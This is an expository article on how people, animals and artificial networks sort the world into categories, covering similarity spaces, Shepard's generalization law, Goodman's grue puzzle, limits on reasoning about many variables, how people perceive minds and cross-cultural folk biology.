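# How non-human minds might sort the world differently from human everyday categories

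## What categories and dimensions are, and why features must be weighted

Categorization is the sorting of things into groups whose members a mind treats as alike for some purpose. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing, using a modest stock of everyday categories such as dog, chair, red and lemon. Animals also sort things. A pigeon that has learned to peck at one picture for food will peck at some new pictures and ignore others. Artificial neural networks sort photographs, sentences and chess positions. Researchers can compare how people, animals and networks sort the same material. In these comparisons, the word "mind" does not imply consciousness. The results bear on the old question of which human categories come from the structure of the world, so that any capable mind would arrive at them, and which come from the human way of looking at it.

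### The basic vocabulary

A category is a set of things that a mind treats as alike for some purpose. If a bowl holds a lemon, a lime and a tennis ball, the category "citrus fruit" includes the lemon and the lime, while "yellow thing" includes the lemon and the ball.

A dimension is a way things can differ by degree, such as yellowness or sourness. Suppose somebody scores the three objects from 0 to 10 on both. The lemon gets 9 for yellowness and 8 for sourness, the lime gets 3 and 9, and the ball gets 8 and 0. Each pair of numbers is a point on a map where things judged more alike lie closer together. This map is called a similarity space, and the list of numbers that places an item in it is the item's embedding. Real embeddings can have thousands of numbers, and there may be no name for what each one measures.

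The distance between two objects is the sum of their differences. From lemon to lime is 6 + 1 = 7, and from lemon to ball is 1 + 8 = 9, so the lemon's nearest neighbor is the lime. If we change only the weight of yellowness, counting it three times, the distances become 19 and 11, and the nearest neighbor is the ball.

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. A large network has billions of these connections, and training adjusts their strengths until the outputs suit the task. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models trained further to answer people.

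Psychologists infer a person's similarity space from behavior. They ask people how alike each pair of items in a collection is, then run multidimensional scaling, a procedure that represents the items as points and shifts them until the distances between them fit the ratings. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on musical pitch. People rate two tones as less alike the further apart they are, except that tones an octave apart seem alike again, so the best-fitting map is a helix with octaves stacked above one another. The method works on anything that can give similarity ratings, and ratings from the language model GPT-3 also produced a helix, although the model was trained only on text.

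A map built from ratings describes behavior, whereas an internal representation is a pattern in a brain or network that carries information about something and that the system uses in processing. Use matters because a pattern can accompany a feature of the input without playing any part in processing. Ku and colleagues compare two ways of testing whether a pattern is used. Neuroscientists can switch chosen nerve cells on and off with light, and computer scientists can replace the activity at one place in a network and see whether the output changes.

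Maps can't fully represent human similarity judgments, because people's judgments break a rule that distances on a map must follow. The direct route between two points on a map is the shortest, so if the lemon is close to both the lime and the ball, the lime and the ball can't be far apart. Sanborn, Heller and colleagues (2021), in *REFRESH*, trace these violations to cases like the fruit bowl, where one item matches a second on one dimension and a third on another, while the second and third match on neither. The psychologist Amos Tversky based a famous criticism of spatial models on such violations in 1977. A natural reading is that people change the weights between comparisons, attending to taste for the lemon and lime and to color for the lemon and ball. A similarity space is therefore best taken as a summary of judgments made under roughly constant attention.

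### The basic level and typicality

The same animal is a beagle, a dog and an animal, but most people who see it will say "dog". The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues called this favored middle level the basic level. In experiments in the 1970s, they asked people to list the features that members of a category share. People could list very few for a broad category such as furniture, many for chair, and only a few more for kitchen chair. Members of a basic-level category have a lot in common but still differ clearly from members of neighboring categories. People name pictures fastest at this level, and children tend to learn its words first.

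In Rosch's account, categories depend on both the world and the mind. Features come in bundles. Things with feathers, for example, usually have wings and beaks, and a category that follows these bundles is useful. How finely it is useful to divide them depends on who is categorizing. A breeder has reason to say "beagle" where a passer-by says "dog". Folk taxonomies, the everyday ranked classifications that communities use without scientific training, have their own favored rank for plants and animals.

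Categories also have better and worse members. People judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and this quality is called typicality. The finding did much to end the older view that a category is a definition, a list of conditions that a thing meets or fails to meet. Sanborn and colleagues discuss the standard counterexample, the category of games, which includes card games, playground games and solitaire. No rule separates games from everything else, and the category has no sharp boundary with sports and pastimes. Its members are linked by family resemblance, meaning that each game is like some other games. Psychologists have modeled categorization as comparing a new item with the central tendency of the category (a prototype model) or with remembered members (an exemplar model). Both kinds of model need a measure of similarity.

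### How far a lesson spreads

Someone who gets sick from one kind of berry will avoid berries that look like it. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed that the spread of such lessons follows the same curve in every species and for every kind of stimulus:

g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here d is the distance between two things in the similarity space, g(d) is the probability that a response learned to one will extend to the other, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. With k = 1, the probability is 37% at a distance of 1, 14% at 2 and 5% at 3, because each unit of distance multiplies it by the same fraction.

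Shepard derived the curve from the problem a learner faces. Some region of the space has the consequence in question (here, poison), and the first berry lies inside it, but the learner doesn't know how large the region is or where its edges are. On a single dimension, a region of length s that contains the first berry also contains a second one at distance d with probability 1 − d/s if d is smaller than s, and with probability zero otherwise. The learner must average this probability over all possible lengths. If the probability density of those lengths is k²s·e^(−ks), which makes very short and very long regions both unlikely, the average is exactly e^(−kd). Other assumptions about the lengths tend to give something close to it.

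The way to measure distance depends on the dimensions. Size and color are separable, meaning a person can easily ignore one while judging the other. The hue and saturation of a color are integral, meaning each interferes with judgments of the other. Adding up the differences, as in the fruit bowl, fits people's judgments best for separable dimensions, while straight-line distance fits best for integral ones.

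Shepard's evidence came from people and pigeons responding to simple laboratory stimuli. The largest later test, Marjieh (2024), first circulated as *Universal Law Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023), used photographs of natural scenes and objects. It collected 390,819 generalization judgments from 2,406 people and found the predicted shape. In *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, bees that had learned to find a reward near a landmark also searched at other positions, and their responses fell off along the predicted curve for both distance and direction from the landmark. The law also applies to how people form categories. *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization* found that when people made up names for unfamiliar objects, the chance that two objects got the same name fell exponentially as the objects became less similar.

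The law is less circular than it may seem. The distances come from the same sort of judgments that the law predicts, but the scaling procedure Shepard used assumes only that similarity falls as distance grows, and the data determine the shape of the fall. The exponential shape is not quite universal, since some experiments give a bell curve, which is flat near the top.

The law gives the shape of the fall-off once the distances are known, but it does not fix the distances, which can differ between minds. A bee and a person can both follow it perfectly and still group the same flowers differently.

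### Why no classification is neutral

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that even a mind without prejudices could not find the right distances between objects by listing everything true of each one and counting the entries they share. By that count, a cygnet and a duckling are exactly as alike as two ducklings, so he called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling.

The lemon, the lime and the ball are enough to show this. They form eight possible sets, including the empty set, and each can be described using only "citrus", "yellow", "and", "or" and "not".

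| Set | A description that picks it out |
|---|---|
| none of them | citrus and not citrus |
| lemon | citrus and yellow |
| lime | citrus and not yellow |
| ball | yellow and not citrus |
| lemon, lime | citrus |
| lemon, ball | yellow |
| lime, ball | citrus or yellow, but not both |
| all three | citrus or yellow |

The lemon and the lime belong together in two of these sets, the one that holds just the pair and the one that holds all three objects. The same is true of the lemon and the ball, and of the lime and the ball. Each member of a pair also belongs to two sets that leave the other out, so six sets contain at least one of them. If resemblance is the number of shared sets divided by the number that contain at least one of the pair, every pair scores 2/6, or one third. All pairs also score the same in larger collections. With n objects there are 2^n sets, and any two objects share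 2^(n−2) of them, so among ten objects every pair shares 256 of the 1,024 sets.

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson finds it surprisingly hard to defend most people's first reply, that "citrus or yellow, but not both" is a trick of language and not a real feature. Excluding features that nothing has doesn't help, because it only removes the empty set from the table and every pair still scores one third. The philosopher David Armstrong instead rejected negative and either-or features, but held that if a thing has two real features, their combination is real too. Suppose yellow and sour are real features of the lemon, so that "yellow and sour" is also a real feature. Being yellow is logically the same as being "yellow, or yellow and sour", which is an either-or feature built from two real ones, and Armstrong rules those out. The only way to avoid this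 is for yellow and sour to be the same feature. Each object then has a single feature and shares it with nothing that differs from it, so every pair scores zero.

Blumson quotes the philosophers James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, who conclude from the theorem that classification based on overall similarity is "hopeless". Blumson instead keeps all the features and gives them unequal weights. If "citrus" has a weight of 3, "yellow" a weight of 1 and everything else in the table zero, the lemon and lime share a weight of 3 out of 4, the lemon and ball share 1 out of 4, and the lime and ball share nothing. Swapping the two weights makes the lemon more similar to the ball than to the lime. A list of approved features is a special case in which every weight is one or zero. Graded weights can also make "red or orange" count for more than "yellow or purple", as it should, since red and orange things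 look somewhat alike.

Weighting features leaves open what the weights measure. Blumson contrasts two readings without choosing between them. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman takes a weight to measure how important a feature is to somebody, while David Lewis takes it to measure how natural the feature is, regardless of who is looking.

### Green, grue and natural selection

Goodman also showed that the choice of features matters for prediction, in a puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) sets out. A thing is "grue" if somebody examines it before some future moment t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. This evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the grue hypothesis predicts that newly examined emeralds will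 be blue from t onward.

Goodman answered the objection that "grue" contains a date by defining a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so to that speaker our word contains the date. The two vocabularies are symmetrical in logic and grammar. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) presents the grue emerald and the ugly duckling as two examples of one kind of relativity, covered by a single general theorem.

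Goodman's solution was that when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, people choose the one whose words are better entrenched, meaning used more often in past predictions. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in almost none, so they choose the hypothesis with "green". Goodman meant this only as a description of how people choose, and it gives no reason to think that a different habit would have worked less well. A mind with a different history of predictions would have different entrenched features, and by Goodman's rule it would choose hypotheses that use those.

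W. V. Quine, Goodman's colleague at Harvard, wanted a firmer basis for this habit. Quine (1969) held that we expect the next emerald to be green because two green emeralds seem more alike to us than two grue emeralds of which only one is green. Some such standard of similarity has to come before learning. If all stimuli were equally alike to a creature, it could not learn from any of them, since a lesson about one would apply equally to everything. Quine therefore called a standard of similarity "in some sense innate" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*). The standard presumably comes from natural selection, which would favor animals whose sense of similarity leads to successful expectations (passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012).

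This explains why an animal's weights should be good enough for its way of life. It is a weaker answer to Goodman, because up to the moment t, animals that tracked grue would have done exactly as well as animals that tracked green, so past selection could not have favored either. Selection also works on each species separately, and bees need to tell different things apart than people do. Quine expected the inborn standard of similarity to change and multiply as a person grows up, and in science to give way to similarities based on theory. Experiments support at least the change with age. Sanborn and colleagues report that when asked to group objects that vary in size and color, young children tend to go by overall likeness, while adults nearly always pick out objects that match exactly on one dimension.

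### What the theorem leaves open

Watanabe's theorem proves that a mind must weight some features above others to find some things more alike than others, but it does not prove that all weightings are equally good. The proof assumes that every set counts equally, which is not evidence about how the world is structured. Some weightings may well fit the world better than others. Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind when, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains, it follows divisions that exist in nature regardless of what people want or do. If such groupings exist, a mind that gives weight to the features that mark them will predict better than one that does not. Different minds would then have a reason to converge, though this does not establish when they would have to.

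Some evidence suggests that people favor certain dimensions partly because of how things in the world vary. Sanborn and colleagues analyzed the features of everyday categories and found that members of a category tend to vary along the dimensions that people find easy to separate, such as shape and color. Bowls, for example, come in many colors and materials but few shapes. A learner with no built-in dimensions came to favor the same dimensions as people by tracking how such categories vary. But bowls come in few shapes because people make them to hold soup. People created part of the structure that a learner finds in artifacts, so the result is weaker evidence about what a mind with no human surroundings would learn.

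Two minds can differ in four ways in how they sort the same things. First, they may have different dimensions available. A dog can smell things about the lemon that no person can, and a text-only language model has only what people have written about its taste. Second, they may weight the dimensions differently, as a cook and a tennis player do when they reach into the bowl. Third, they may differ in the number and boundaries of their categories. One person may use a single name for lemons and limes while another uses two, even if they agree completely about how alike the fruits are. Fourth, they may represent categories in different forms, such as a rule ("yellow and sour"), a store of remembered lemons, or a long list of numbers. A rule and a store of examples may give every familiar fruit the same label, so the difference may not show until something unfamiliar turns up, such as a sweet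 lemon or a yellow lime.

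## How many dimensions people can reason about at once

The fruit-bowl map had two dimensions, yellowness and sourness, and most people can hold both in mind while comparing a lemon with a lime. Real objects differ in many more ways, and how many of these a person can use depends on the task. People use many dimensions to recognize a friend's face, with no noticeable effort, but they find it very hard to work out deliberately how dimensions act together once there are about four.

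### A limit near four

In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) measured this limit with statistical interactions. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. If fertilizer helps a plant in the sun but harms it in the shade, fertilizer and light have a two-way interaction. If that pattern holds in sand but reverses in clay, the interaction is three-way. Each further condition that changes the whole pattern adds another variable.

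The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reports an experiment in which 30 academics completed partial descriptions of interactions between made-up variables to match bar graphs. The participants were used to interpreting this kind of data. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and one participant said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". On five-way interactions, the participants did no better than chance.

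People normally deal with a complicated problem by splitting it into parts, and Halford and colleagues chose interactions because they are hard to split. For example, suppose three switches control one lamp, which is on whenever an odd number of them are up. Someone who looks at only two of the switches learns nothing about the lamp, because the third can still turn it on or off. With five switches under the same rule, even looking at four gives no information. This is an extreme case, but in any interaction, a conclusion based on only some of the variables can be wrong once the others are considered.

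Results from thirty people reading one kind of graph are narrow evidence for a limit on human thought. In *Planning Following Stroke*, Andrews, Halford and colleagues (2014) looked for the same limit using a puzzle in which people move colored disks between poles to reach a target arrangement. They classified each puzzle by the number of variables a person must relate in its hardest step, which was two, three or four. Among 83 people, 43 of whom had had a stroke, this number predicted difficulty well. However, it overlapped with simpler measures, such as the number of moves, so the puzzle isolates the limit less cleanly than the graphs do.

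People get around the limit by chunking, which means recoding several variables as one. In an example from *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a baker treats "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as a single step. Andrews and colleagues use the example of speed, which relates distance to time. A driver can read speed from the position of a speedometer needle without thinking about either quantity. But while variables are chunked, people lose access to the relation between them. The driver can't work out from the needle alone how the speed would change if the same trip took twice as long.

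Notation helps in a similar way. Someone who knows the rule for the lamp can handle twenty switches on paper by multiplying the scores one at a time, since each step involves only the product so far, the next score and the new product. The limit therefore applies to the hardest step of a problem, and even a long problem can consist of easy steps.

The participants in the experiment could not grasp a five-way relation as a whole without a notation to break it up. This doesn't support Halford's stronger claim, which he made to the university, that four dimensions are the most people can conceive of and that we could not understand a five-dimensional world. Mathematicians regularly prove theorems about five-dimensional spaces by writing each point as a list of five numbers and working on a few of them at once.

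### Sorting by a single dimension

People can manage about four dimensions when a task forces them to consider them all together, but they often use just one when they are free to choose. Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987), in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, gave students drawings of ten cartoon animals that varied in head shape, number of legs, body markings and tail length. The students had to sort them into two equal groups in whatever way seemed natural.

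The ten animals formed two families. One family had a typical member with, say, a round head, four legs, stripes and a long tail, and four other members that each differed from it in one feature. The other family had the same structure around an animal with the opposite features. When the animals are sorted by family, two animals in the same group share 2.4 of their four features on average, and two in different groups share 1.3. Sorting by number of legs gives 2.2 and 1.4. Sorting by family therefore groups the animals better by overall similarity, and the families have the family-resemblance structure of everyday categories like "game". Medin and colleagues expected students to sort by family.

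No student did. Every one of them sorted by a single feature, and the result survived a series of attempts to change it:

- With six features in place of four, 19 of 20 students still used one.
- Students whom the experimenters told to use all the features also used one.
- When the experimenters explained that the animals came from two genetically related groups, 49 of 50 students used one.
- When each feature had three possible values, so that no feature could divide the animals evenly, 14 of 41 students found a way to use one anyway. Some measured tiny accidental differences between tails of the same nominal length.

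In the last of these experiments, eight students did produce the two families, but only one described a method based on overall similarity. Most of the others started from one feature and used a second to place the leftovers. This fits the model in Ahn and Medin's *A Two-stage Categorization Model of Family Resemblance Sorting* (1989), in which people first look for a defining feature and use it to form their first groups.

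The students also disagreed about which feature to use. Of the 19 who sorted the six-feature animals by one dimension, ten chose head shape, three chose markings, three chose the smile, two chose the antennae and one chose the tail. The structure of the set didn't favor any of these features, so the group boundaries came from the students rather than the animals.

People stopped sorting by single features when they could see a reason for several features to go together. In a later experiment, 38 students sorted lists of symptoms that included two pairs, and the symptoms in each pair always occurred together. One pair had an obvious link, such as earache and dizziness, which an ear infection can cause, and the other did not. Twenty-one students sorted by the linked pair, seven by the unlinked pair and four by a single symptom that also divided the lists evenly. Students also produced family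 groupings when they sorted descriptions of women as outgoing, energetic, entertaining or bold, or as the opposite of these. A quarter did so when the descriptions repeated the same words, and over 70% did when the wording varied from one woman to the next.

Medin and colleagues suggest that everyday categories hold together because their features are connected. For example, a bird that lays eggs needs a nest, and building the nest in a tree is practical for an animal that flies. On this view, people can have a category such as "bird", which has no defining feature, and still fail to build a similar one from ten unfamiliar drawings, because they see no reason for the drawings' features to belong together.

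The preference for sorting by one dimension also depends on the procedure. *Constructing concepts without feedback* (Doan and Vigo, 2025) reviews experiments in which people could make any number of groups. In some of these, people sorted by two dimensions when that gave the more intuitive grouping. In other experiments, people placed cards one at a time beneath a typical member of each category. They sorted by overall similarity when they laid the cards face down, and by one feature when they could see the cards they had already placed. Seeing a whole group at once may encourage people to look for something that all its members share.

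In their own experiment, Doan and Vigo gave people part of a category to complete. Without any feedback, people readily learned to complete categories with an either-or pattern, like "citrus or yellow, but not both" in the fruit bowl, which requires attention to two dimensions. So people strongly prefer to sort by one dimension, but they can use more. People who are told after each answer whether they are right can also master some categories they would not discover alone.

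### Whether overall similarity is easy or hard

Psychologists disagree about why people prefer to sort by one dimension. According to differentiation theory, a person first sees an object as an undifferentiated whole and needs time and effort to separate it into features. Sorting by overall similarity should then be quick and easy, and sorting by one dimension should take more effort. According to combination theory, a person starts with separate features and combines them if they have the time and mental resources, so a hurried person should sort by one dimension more often.

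Researchers found that hurried people relied more on a single dimension when grouping objects, at least when the dimensions were separable, like size and brightness. Earlier experiments had seemed to support differentiation theory. They showed people three objects and asked which two belonged together, and people under time pressure seemed to choose by overall similarity more often. But the analysis confused the two strategies. Suppose two squares have exactly the same brightness but differ greatly in size, while a third square is close to one of them in both respects. A person who goes by overall similarity picks the close pair, and so does a person who looks only at size. Researchers need a series of choices to tell which strategy a person is using.

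In *The Rapid Synthesis of Integral Stimuli*, Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2025) tested differentiation theory on the case that should suit it best. They used small red squares that differed in brightness and saturation, which are integral dimensions and so hard to judge separately. Students saw three squares for either a tenth of a second or two seconds and picked the odd one out. The planned analysis of the first experiment, which assigned one strategy to each student, found no effect of viewing time, because nearly all the students relied on overall similarity in both conditions. A finer analysis assigned a strategy to each block of eight choices. The share of blocks in which students relied on a single dimension rose from about 2% at two seconds to 12% at a tenth of a second, and a second experiment gave nearly the same result, 1% and 14%.

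A third experiment measured how far apart the squares looked to people. When Edmunds and colleagues used those distances to reanalyze the pooled data, one-dimensional blocks rose from 9% to 32%. Combination theory predicts a rise, while differentiation theory predicts a fall or no change. But even in a tenth of a second, about two thirds of the blocks followed overall similarity, so people combine these two dimensions very fast. Edmunds and colleagues note that no independent laboratory has yet repeated the finding, and that one of their own earlier experiments, with drawings of boats, showed the opposite trend over part of the range of viewing times.

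Response times support the same conclusion for features in separate places. Thomas, Kapoor and Srinivasan (2025), in *Combination and Differentiation Theories of Categorization*, trained students to classify drawings of fish with five features. Students who had to use all five features took 4.0 seconds per fish, compared with 0.9 seconds for students who needed only one fin. Some of the extra time is spent moving the eyes, so to estimate how much, another group counted small letters printed inside all five features, which took 3.2 seconds. Thomas and colleagues argue that the remaining 0.8 seconds or so was spent remembering which category each feature suggested.

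That experiment tested categories that people had only just learned, so it can't show that they assemble a familiar object in the same slow way. Together with the colored squares, it still favors combination theory. It also makes it plausible that Medin's students used one feature because that took the least effort.

### Perception and spaces of many dimensions

These limits apply to deliberate comparison. Perception uses many more dimensions, and a model of how people judge the similarity of everyday objects has 68. Someone who sees a dog combines its dimensions before deliberate thought begins, and can then reason about "dog" as a single item, or chunk. A person who recognizes thousands of objects may be unable to state a rule that separates dogs from wolves. A fair comparison between people and an artificial network therefore has to specify whether it concerns people's quick judgments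 or the rules they can state.

Deliberate intuition about such large spaces is poor because it comes from a three-dimensional world. A ball illustrates the problem. In any number of dimensions, a ball is the set of points no farther from a center than a given radius. In two dimensions it is a disk. Shrinking a ball to 90% of its radius scales it by 0.9 in every dimension, so its volume is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 in three dimensions and by 0.9^d in d dimensions. By the same reasoning, half of a ball's volume lies within 0.5^(1/d) times the radius from the center.

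| Dimensions | Share of volume within 90% of the radius | Part of the radius that holds half the volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 71% |
| 3 | 73% | 79% |
| 10 | 35% | 93% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99.3% |

A random point in a hundred-dimensional ball almost certainly lies just under the surface. An example with people helps show why. Suppose a person is roughly average in a trait if they fall in the middle half of the population. If traits vary independently, one person in eight is roughly average in all of three traits, and about one in a million is roughly average in all of twenty. A category whose members vary independently in many ways may therefore have no members near its center, so its prototype doesn't closely resemble any of them.

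With many dimensions, nearly all pairs of objects can also end up about equally far apart. If every object gets a random score between 0 and 1 on each of d independent dimensions, the squared distance between two objects is a sum of d terms. Its average grows in proportion to d, but its typical variation grows only with the square root of d. The variation is about 68% of the average in three dimensions, 12% in a hundred and 1% in ten thousand. A mind that gave equal weight to thousands of unrelated dimensions would therefore come close to the situation in Watanabe's theorem, where everything resembles everything else to the same degree.

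Three-dimensional space has room for only three directions that are all perpendicular to one another, and a hundred-dimensional space has room for only a hundred. But two directions picked at random in a hundred-dimensional space are typically within about six degrees of perpendicular, so far more than a hundred can be nearly perpendicular. A representation with a hundred numbers can therefore keep many more than a hundred distinctions almost separate, with a little interference between them.

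Real collections of objects are rarely this extreme, because the calculations assume that the dimensions are independent, while the features of real things are correlated. A hundred measurements of birds may vary in only a handful of substantially different ways, which leaves some birds much closer together than others. People can do these calculations without picturing a hundred dimensions, because the expression 0.9^d depends only on the number of dimensions, d, and can be worked out on a calculator.

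### Sorting minds

People sort minds as well as objects, and they seem to use very few dimensions to do it. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner surveyed people online about 13 characters. Seven were living human forms, ranging from a seven-week-old fetus to the respondent, and the others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot (Harvard Gazette, *What does it mean to have a mind*, 2007). The 2,399 respondents compared the characters in pairs on 18 mental capacities; for example, they might judge which of two characters was better able to feel pain (Science News, *Two dimensions of mind perception*).

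The researchers then averaged the ratings for each character and ran a factor analysis, which combines ratings that rise and fall together into a smaller number of summary dimensions. Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation. Experience, which covered eleven capacities including hunger, fear, pain and joy, accounted for 88%, and agency, which covered seven including self-control, memory, planning and thought, accounted for 8%. According to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), a typical human is high on both, a dog is high on experience and low on agency, and a robot has moderate agency and little experience.

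Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argue in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that it was premature to conclude from this that people think of mental life as having two parts. The map may show how people distinguish a dog from a robot without showing how they think a mind is organized. Four studies that examined that organization more directly found three groups of capacities, which Weisman and colleagues call body, heart and mind. According to the abstract (reproduced in MindBlog, 2017), each group includes aspects of both experience and agency.

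The two results are compatible. Across Gray's characters, hunger and joy go together because people credit a dog with both and a robot with neither. But someone thinking about a beetle may be sure that it gets hungry and doubt that it feels joy, and an analysis of many such judgments will separate the two capacities. When Weisman and colleagues repeated Gray's original procedure, they recovered Gray's two dimensions, so the same research team found different numbers of dimensions depending on the question it asked.

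*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites work that found one, two or three dimensions, and *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) adds a model with five. Researchers can also test indirectly whether people expect a robot to act on a false belief, for instance by looking for an object where the robot last saw it. Most indirect measures of this kind do not match what people say outright about the robot's mind.

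All of these dimensions describe the people doing the judging. For example, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* reports that people rated the chatbot ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its responses to three short prompts, even though the system had not changed. A factor analysis of such ratings can show how people sort minds, but not how many ways minds differ.

A scheme for animal consciousness that Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton proposed in 2020, in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, is meant to describe the animals. It has five dimensions:

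- perceptual richness, the amount of detail in what an animal consciously perceives, which can differ from one sense to another;
- evaluative richness, the range and fineness of its good and bad feelings;
- unity, how far its experience at one moment forms a single whole;
- temporality, how far its experience connects the present with the past and future;
- selfhood, how far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world.

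The three researchers chose these dimensions to organize evidence about behavior and brains, rather than deriving them from a survey of people's opinions. The list could therefore be wrong about animal minds even if it matched what people believe about them. An octopus has most of its nerve cells in its arms, which raises a question about its unity. Scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and how long ago, which bears on their temporality. Neither fact shows where the animal stands on the other four dimensions.

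Birch and colleagues reject the everyday habit of ranking species on one scale from less to more conscious. A single ranking would require weights for all five dimensions, and different weights could rank the same animals differently, as with the lemon, the lime and the ball.

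## Living things: folk taxonomies, evolutionary trees and models of DNA

Living things are a good test of how closely categories match the world, because their evolutionary relationships don't depend on human interests. All known organisms descend from common ancestors, and biologists can work out the order in which their lineages split. Researchers can compare this history with how villagers, students, gardeners and artificial networks sort the same organisms.

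### The ranks of folk biology

The anthropologist Brent Berlin found that folk taxonomies in many societies use the same few ranks. Atran (1998), in *Folk biology and the anthropology of science*, gives examples of each:

| Rank | A plant | An animal |
|---|---|---|
| Folk kingdom | plant | animal |
| Life form | tree | mammal |
| Generic species | oak | dog |
| Folk-specific | white oak | poodle |
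| Folk-varietal | swamp white oak | toy poodle |

The anthropologist Scott Atran calls the middle rank "generic species" because most people have no use for the scientific distinction between genus and species. In any one place, most of the trees and large animals that people notice are the only local species of their genus.

A rank in a folk taxonomy is more than a level in a hierarchy, because people have general expectations about the kinds that share it. They assume that each kind at the rank of oaks and dogs has a hidden nature that makes its members look and behave as they do, so they think of even a white, three-legged tiger cub as belonging to a striped, four-legged kind. Furniture and vehicles also form hierarchies, with chairs and cars on the same level, but people conclude nothing about cars from the fact that chairs share their level.

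Most evidence that these ranks recur comes from anthropologists who recorded the plant and animal names of small-scale societies. The generic-species rank has by far the most categories, usually with simple names like "oak". Names at the rank below typically add a word, as in "white oak". Among large vertebrates and flowering plants, generic species often match a scientific genus or species. The match is looser elsewhere. "Bat", for example, covers a whole order of mammals.

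Culture has more influence on the lower ranks. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala distinguish red mahogany from white, although the red kind seems to be no redder. They prefer the red kind for its deeper grain. Atran traces the names to the winds, since the Maya associate red with the east wind, which brings rain, and white with the deceptive north wind.

Some of this fieldwork was informal. Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996) point out in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* that it is often unclear whether the people interviewed were typical of their community or local experts. The fieldwork is therefore better evidence that the ranks recur across societies than that everyone in a society fills them the same way.

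Experiments support the special status of the generic-species rank. Atran and his collaborators told 12 Itza' Maya and 21 people raised in Michigan that all members of some category had an unfamiliar property, such as a disease. They then asked whether all members of a broader category had it too. Both groups were fairly willing to extend a property from black vultures to all vultures, but much less willing to extend it from vultures to all birds.

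The Michigan result is surprising because in Rosch's experiments the basic level for American students was "tree" or "fish", one rank higher. In another study, American students on a nature walk had no name more specific than "tree" for 75% of the species they saw. Many Americans can't tell a beech from an elm, yet they expect the two to differ in hidden properties.

Medin and Waxman describe two explanations for the agreement between cultures. Berlin holds that the main categories stand out in nature, while Atran holds that they reflect universal properties of the human mind. Atran argues that people who can't tell beeches from elms must already expect such categories to matter. Coley and colleagues suggest language as a simpler source of this expectation. Anyone who knows that a red oak is a kind of oak, and that an oak is a kind of tree, can work out which rank has the simple names and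 assume that it matters. Atran replies that a name can mark a category as important but can't explain why people expect its members to share a hidden nature. The experiment doesn't settle this, because both groups speak languages that give this rank simple names.

### How much people differ

People who use the same ranks can still group animals differently. In a 1997 study, López, Atran and colleagues compared Itza' Maya with University of Michigan students. Each participant sorted cards naming local mammals into piles of animals that belonged together by nature. Participants then merged their piles step by step, and later split the original piles into smaller ones. The researchers measured the distance between two animals by the stage at which they first shared a pile, then averaged these distances to produce one taxonomy for each group.

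Both taxonomies broadly agreed with the scientific one, especially at the level of families such as cats and dogs, but they also differed from it in some of the same ways. Both groups put the cat family next to the dog family, apparently because both contain large, fierce animals, although dogs are more closely related to weasels and raccoons than to cats. Both groups put the opossum with skunks and porcupines, which it resembles in looks and habits. The opossum is the only marsupial in either region, so neither group had another to compare it with.

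The two groups differed most in their use of ecology. Itza' participants put monkeys, squirrels and relatives of the raccoon together as tree-dwellers, and set the otter apart because it lives in water. The students sorted mostly by size. Itza' participants classified bats as birds. The students, who had learned that bats are mammals, placed them beside rats, but bats are no more closely related to rats than to cats.

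People can notice the same features of an animal and still classify it differently. Itza' participants recognized that foxes have a dog's snout and paws, but judged them closer to cats because of their size and hunting habits. The students placed foxes with dogs. In terms of the fruit bowl example, both groups had the same dimensions available but weighted them differently.

The groups also disagreed about typicality. The students treated squirrels and raccoons as more typical mammals than bobcats, while Itza' participants chose jaguars and mountain lions, which they regard as the truest animals of the forest. People can therefore judge a typical member by an ideal rather than an average. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) similarly asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices which of 48 trees were good examples of a tree. Closeness to the average did not determine either group's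 answers.

The largest difference appeared when people used their categories to make predictions. Suppose wolves and deer have one disease, and wolves and coyotes have another. Which disease are all the other mammals on an island more likely to have? Psychologists expected people to choose the first disease, because one that affects two very different mammals probably affects many others. According to Coley and colleagues, the students chose the more diverse pair's disease 96% of the time, and Itza' participants 35% of the time.

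Itza' participants understood the value of a varied sample. When buying corn, they preferred to inspect one cob from each of two bags rather than two cobs from the same bag. But when reasoning about diseases, they considered how infection spreads. One woman expected a disease of rats and mice to spread further than one shared by tapirs and squirrels. She reasoned that rats and mice live close enough together to infect each other, while tapirs and squirrels could share a disease only if something like a biting bat had carried it between them.

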